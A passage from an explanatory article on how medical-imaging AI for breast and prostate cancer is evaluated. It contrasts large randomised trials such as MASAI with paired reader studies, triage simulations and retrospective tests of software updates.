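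MASAI's result also depends on the Swedish programme's practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. The software could replace one reading while a person still saw every woman's images. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that in the United States one radiologist normally reads each scan. Software that cleared a mammogram there could leave the woman with no human reader, which MASAI didn't test.

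### The case for reader studies

Reader studies have a practical advantage over trials like MASAI, which are slow and very large because the disease they look for is rare. MASAI's interim analysis compared two arms of about 40,000 women each, and radiologists found roughly 450 cancers in total. LUNA25's readers saw 300 nodules, 100 of them cancers.

Pairing reduces the number of patients needed even further, because both sides see the same patients and differences between patients largely cancel out. The 61 prostate readers needed 360 men to show that the algorithm raised their sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8%, and they finished in four months. A trial that randomly gave half of the men an aided reading and half an unaided one would need about 1,060 men with cancer in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the same gain. If a third of the men had cancer, the trial would need more than 6,000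 men in total, and in a screening population where 4% had cancer, it would need more than 50,000. All of them would need a biopsy or years of follow-up.

No patient's treatment depends on a reader study, so researchers can test arrangements that would be too risky to try in a clinic. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, reused PI-CAI's data to simulate a service in which the algorithm diagnoses the clear cases by itself. It handled 195 of 400 scans, with 94.7% sensitivity and 94.7% specificity. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a similar simulation on 30,724 Norwegian examinations. Sending only the high-risk ones for a second reading would cut radiologists' reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that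 screening had found. The simulations assume that doctors would read the remaining scans as they did before. The evidence on how rarity affects reading gives some reason to doubt this, because removing the obvious negatives would make cancer more common in the remaining scans, and doctors might well find more of it.

This kind of test can also reveal a weak system before it is used on patients. The small prostate model by Monfared and colleagues, for example, did no better than guessing on outside images. Langkilde, Gren and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI for prostate cancer detection in biparametric-MRI screening population data*, trained and tested an algorithm on scans from a Swedish screening trial. According to Ward, in *AI comes under scrutiny in Swedish prostate MRI study*, its specificity was lower than the radiologists', and the researchers urged careful validation. A screening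 service that had installed it without testing it first might have discovered this through needless biopsies in healthy men.

A bad result in a reader study is more informative than a good one. An algorithm that loses to doctors on clean scans under study conditions is unlikely to replace them on a ward, although it might still help them if it catches what they miss. An algorithm that wins is worth testing on patients. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* describes software that went through each stage. Its AUC was 0.93 on pooled outside scans, although only 0.83 on one public collection. Nine clinicians then had an accuracy of 0.86 with its help and 0.80 without. When the researchers ran it on 1,978 consecutive patients, the AUC was 0.92 and radiologists' workload was 32% lower.

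Trials as large as MASAI, which randomised about a hundred thousand women, are unlikely to be repeated for each software update, so reader studies and retrospective tests also have to be used to assess new versions. MASAI used version 1.7 of a commercial program, and the company has since released version 2.1. On Norwegian mammograms, version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A programme that follows MASAI's rule with the new version would therefore send more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists, but it should not expect the software to flag more of the cancers that screening misses.

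Prostate MRI does not yet have an equivalent of the MASAI trial. According to MedImaging International's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* (2026), University College London is leading PARADIGM, a prospective trial in several countries that tests whether AI can match expert radiologists at finding significant cancers. It started in 2026, two years after the PI-CAI comparison with the panel was published.
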